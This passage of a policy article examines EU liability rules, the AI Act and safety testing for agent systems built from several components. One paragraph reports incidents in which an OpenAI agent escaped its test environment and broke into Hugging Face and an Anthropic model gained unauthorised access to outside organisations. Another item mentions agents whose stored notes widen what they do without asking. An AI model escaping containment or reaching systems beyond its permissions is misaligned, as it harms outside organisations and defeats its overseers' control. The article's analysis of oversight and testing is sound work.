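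The recruiter is in a weak position too. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis which warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. A recruiter who receives only a shortlist can't easily notice who is missing from it. C could make the recruiter's oversight more useful by also showing the rejected applicants and the reasons for each rejection.

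D can't blame the agent's autonomy either, at least for how the agent handles personal data. Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that legal responsibility stays with the organisation that deploys an agent and determines the purpose of the processing.

A revised EU directive on product liability, which takes effect in late 2026, explicitly covers software and AI. It requires producers to compensate people for damage from defective products, even if the producers weren't negligent. Nannini and colleagues expect courts to treat a breach of the AI Act as strong evidence of a defect. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so other compensation claims depend largely on 27 sets of national law.

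### Four proposed categories of risk

The AI Act calls for a taxonomy of the systemic risks from general-purpose models. Nannini and colleagues find that no EU instrument requires one for compound systems, and they propose four categories that it should include:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading | An error in one component spreads through others | A misread taxi fare becomes an overpayment |
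| Emergent | Components that are safe individually cause harm together | Trading agents react alike and destabilise an energy market |
| Attribution | A chain of suppliers obscures who is responsible | The recruitment agent |
| Temporal | Small changes add up until the system is outside the limits that its provider assessed | An agent's stored notes gradually widen what it does without asking |

The energy market example comes from *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), which used imagined scenarios to identify harms that nobody could deduce by studying single components. Scenarios are a good way to find possible risks, but they don't show how common those risks are.

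Nannini and colleagues present the four categories as a direction for research, and the categories would need testing on real failures. They overlap, since the recruitment failure was both cascading and hard to attribute. Three of them describe how harm comes about, while attribution describes a difficulty in assigning responsibility.

Even so, a required list could improve assessments that now cover only one company's product. If an agent delegates work to another company's agent, the first company's assessment may leave out the people affected by the second agent.

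### The Commission's first inquiries

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first major challenge involves models that were still being tested. In two incidents that came to light over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

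Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient. The office then sent the companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

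The Commission hadn't announced a formal investigation by 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January, while a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

In these cases, one company supplied the model and ran the test, so there is little doubt about which company should answer for the incidents. However, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape a test environment. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act would protect outsiders less from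 an agent in testing than from a released one, even though either can break into their systems.

### Tools and harnesses added after release

Several large developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Even if a model doesn't change after release, its risk can rise if someone builds a better harness or connects a new tool. If a framework requires tests only before release, those tests won't detect the added risk.

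*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One criterion was whether a framework explains how later improvements, such as further training, new tools and better harnesses, affect the assessment of a model's capabilities. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less. Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with 50% each. Anthropic took widely available improvements into account, and Microsoft promised new tests at least every six months to measure progress in areas such as tooling.

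Seven frameworks also scored 10% or less on how often the company would repeat its tests. Naver, a South Korean company, was more specific than most and promised to retest every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Fixed intervals are easy for outsiders to verify but can leave long gaps. If a much better harness appears a week after a six-monthly test, the next test is still about 25 weeks away.

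These scores measure written promises, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. SaferAI, which produced the review, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the reviewers had scored.

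The review is still good evidence that outsiders can't learn much from most frameworks about when a company will test again. Stronger legal penalties may not fix this. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to keep its promises but also to make them vague.

### When a change should trigger a new test

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system may need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a software update creates a new product if it changes the product's functions or performance in an unforeseen way, changes the hazard or raises the risk, and reaches the market or goes into use.

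Nannini and colleagues apply these rules to agents. An agent that picks a tool from a list the provider has already assessed hasn't changed in the legal sense, but one whose model continues to learn from its users after release may have changed. Gradual drift is the hardest case, because an agent that accumulates memories or finds new ways to combine its tools never changes at one identifiable moment.

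The rule for updates is hard to apply in practice because a developer often can't know whether a change has raised the risk without testing it. In the coding experiments described earlier, one model was equally capable in two harnesses, but attacks succeeded far more often in one than in the other. A developer who moved from the safer harness to the riskier one would have noticed nothing wrong in everyday use.

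A sensible policy is therefore to run a short test after any change to the model, harness, tools or permissions, and a full test if the short one finds a difference. If the current version causes harm in 5% of test tasks, about 20 runs of each version give a developer a good chance of detecting a rise to 50%. An 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% requires about 430 runs of each. A short test can reveal a dangerous combination of components, but it can't reliably detect a modest increase in risk. A new tool that can make payments or delete files probably deserves the full test whatever the short test finds.

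Nannini and colleagues also recommend regularly saving a record of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so the provider can tell drift from random variation. Such records wouldn't have revealed the problem in the recruitment example, because nothing in C's own software had changed. C would have needed to run the same test applications, including some with foreign degrees, every week and compare the rankings.

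### The cost of testing every combination

Ten models, ten harnesses and ten sets of tools can form 1,000 different systems. At 430 runs each, testing them all would take 430,000 runs. There are cheaper plans, but each can miss something:

| Plan | Systems tested | Runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,000 | 430,000 | Increases too small for 430 runs to detect |
| Every pair of components once | 100 | 43,000 | Also harm that requires three particular components |
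| One change at a time from a starting system | 28 | 12,040 | Also harm that requires two or more changes together |

In the second plan, testers number the models, harnesses and tool sets from 0 to 9. They test every model with every harness, and choose the tool set for each pair by adding the two numbers and keeping the last digit. For example, model 3 in harness 9 gets tool set 2. The tests then cover each pairing of a model with a harness, a model with a tool set, and a harness with a tool set exactly once. After a bad result, testers still need further tests to find which components are responsible.

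The 1,000 combinations are mainly a problem for the model supplier, whose customers choose the other components. An integrator rarely faces this problem, because it sells one combination and has to test only one more for each replacement it considers. The supplier could test each new model in a few popular harnesses and in one designed to get the most dangerous performance out of the model. If it published which harnesses it used, integrators would know how far the results applied to their own systems.

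Testing can't cover everything that even one system might do. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent with k tools can follow up to kⁿ paths in n steps, so ten tools and six steps allow up to a million. Removing one tool leaves at most 9⁶, or 531,441, so nearly half the possible paths no longer need testing. If C's recruitment agent only has to rank applicants, C can leave out the tool that sends email, and it won't have to test whether the agent might send rejections before the recruiter has read the list.
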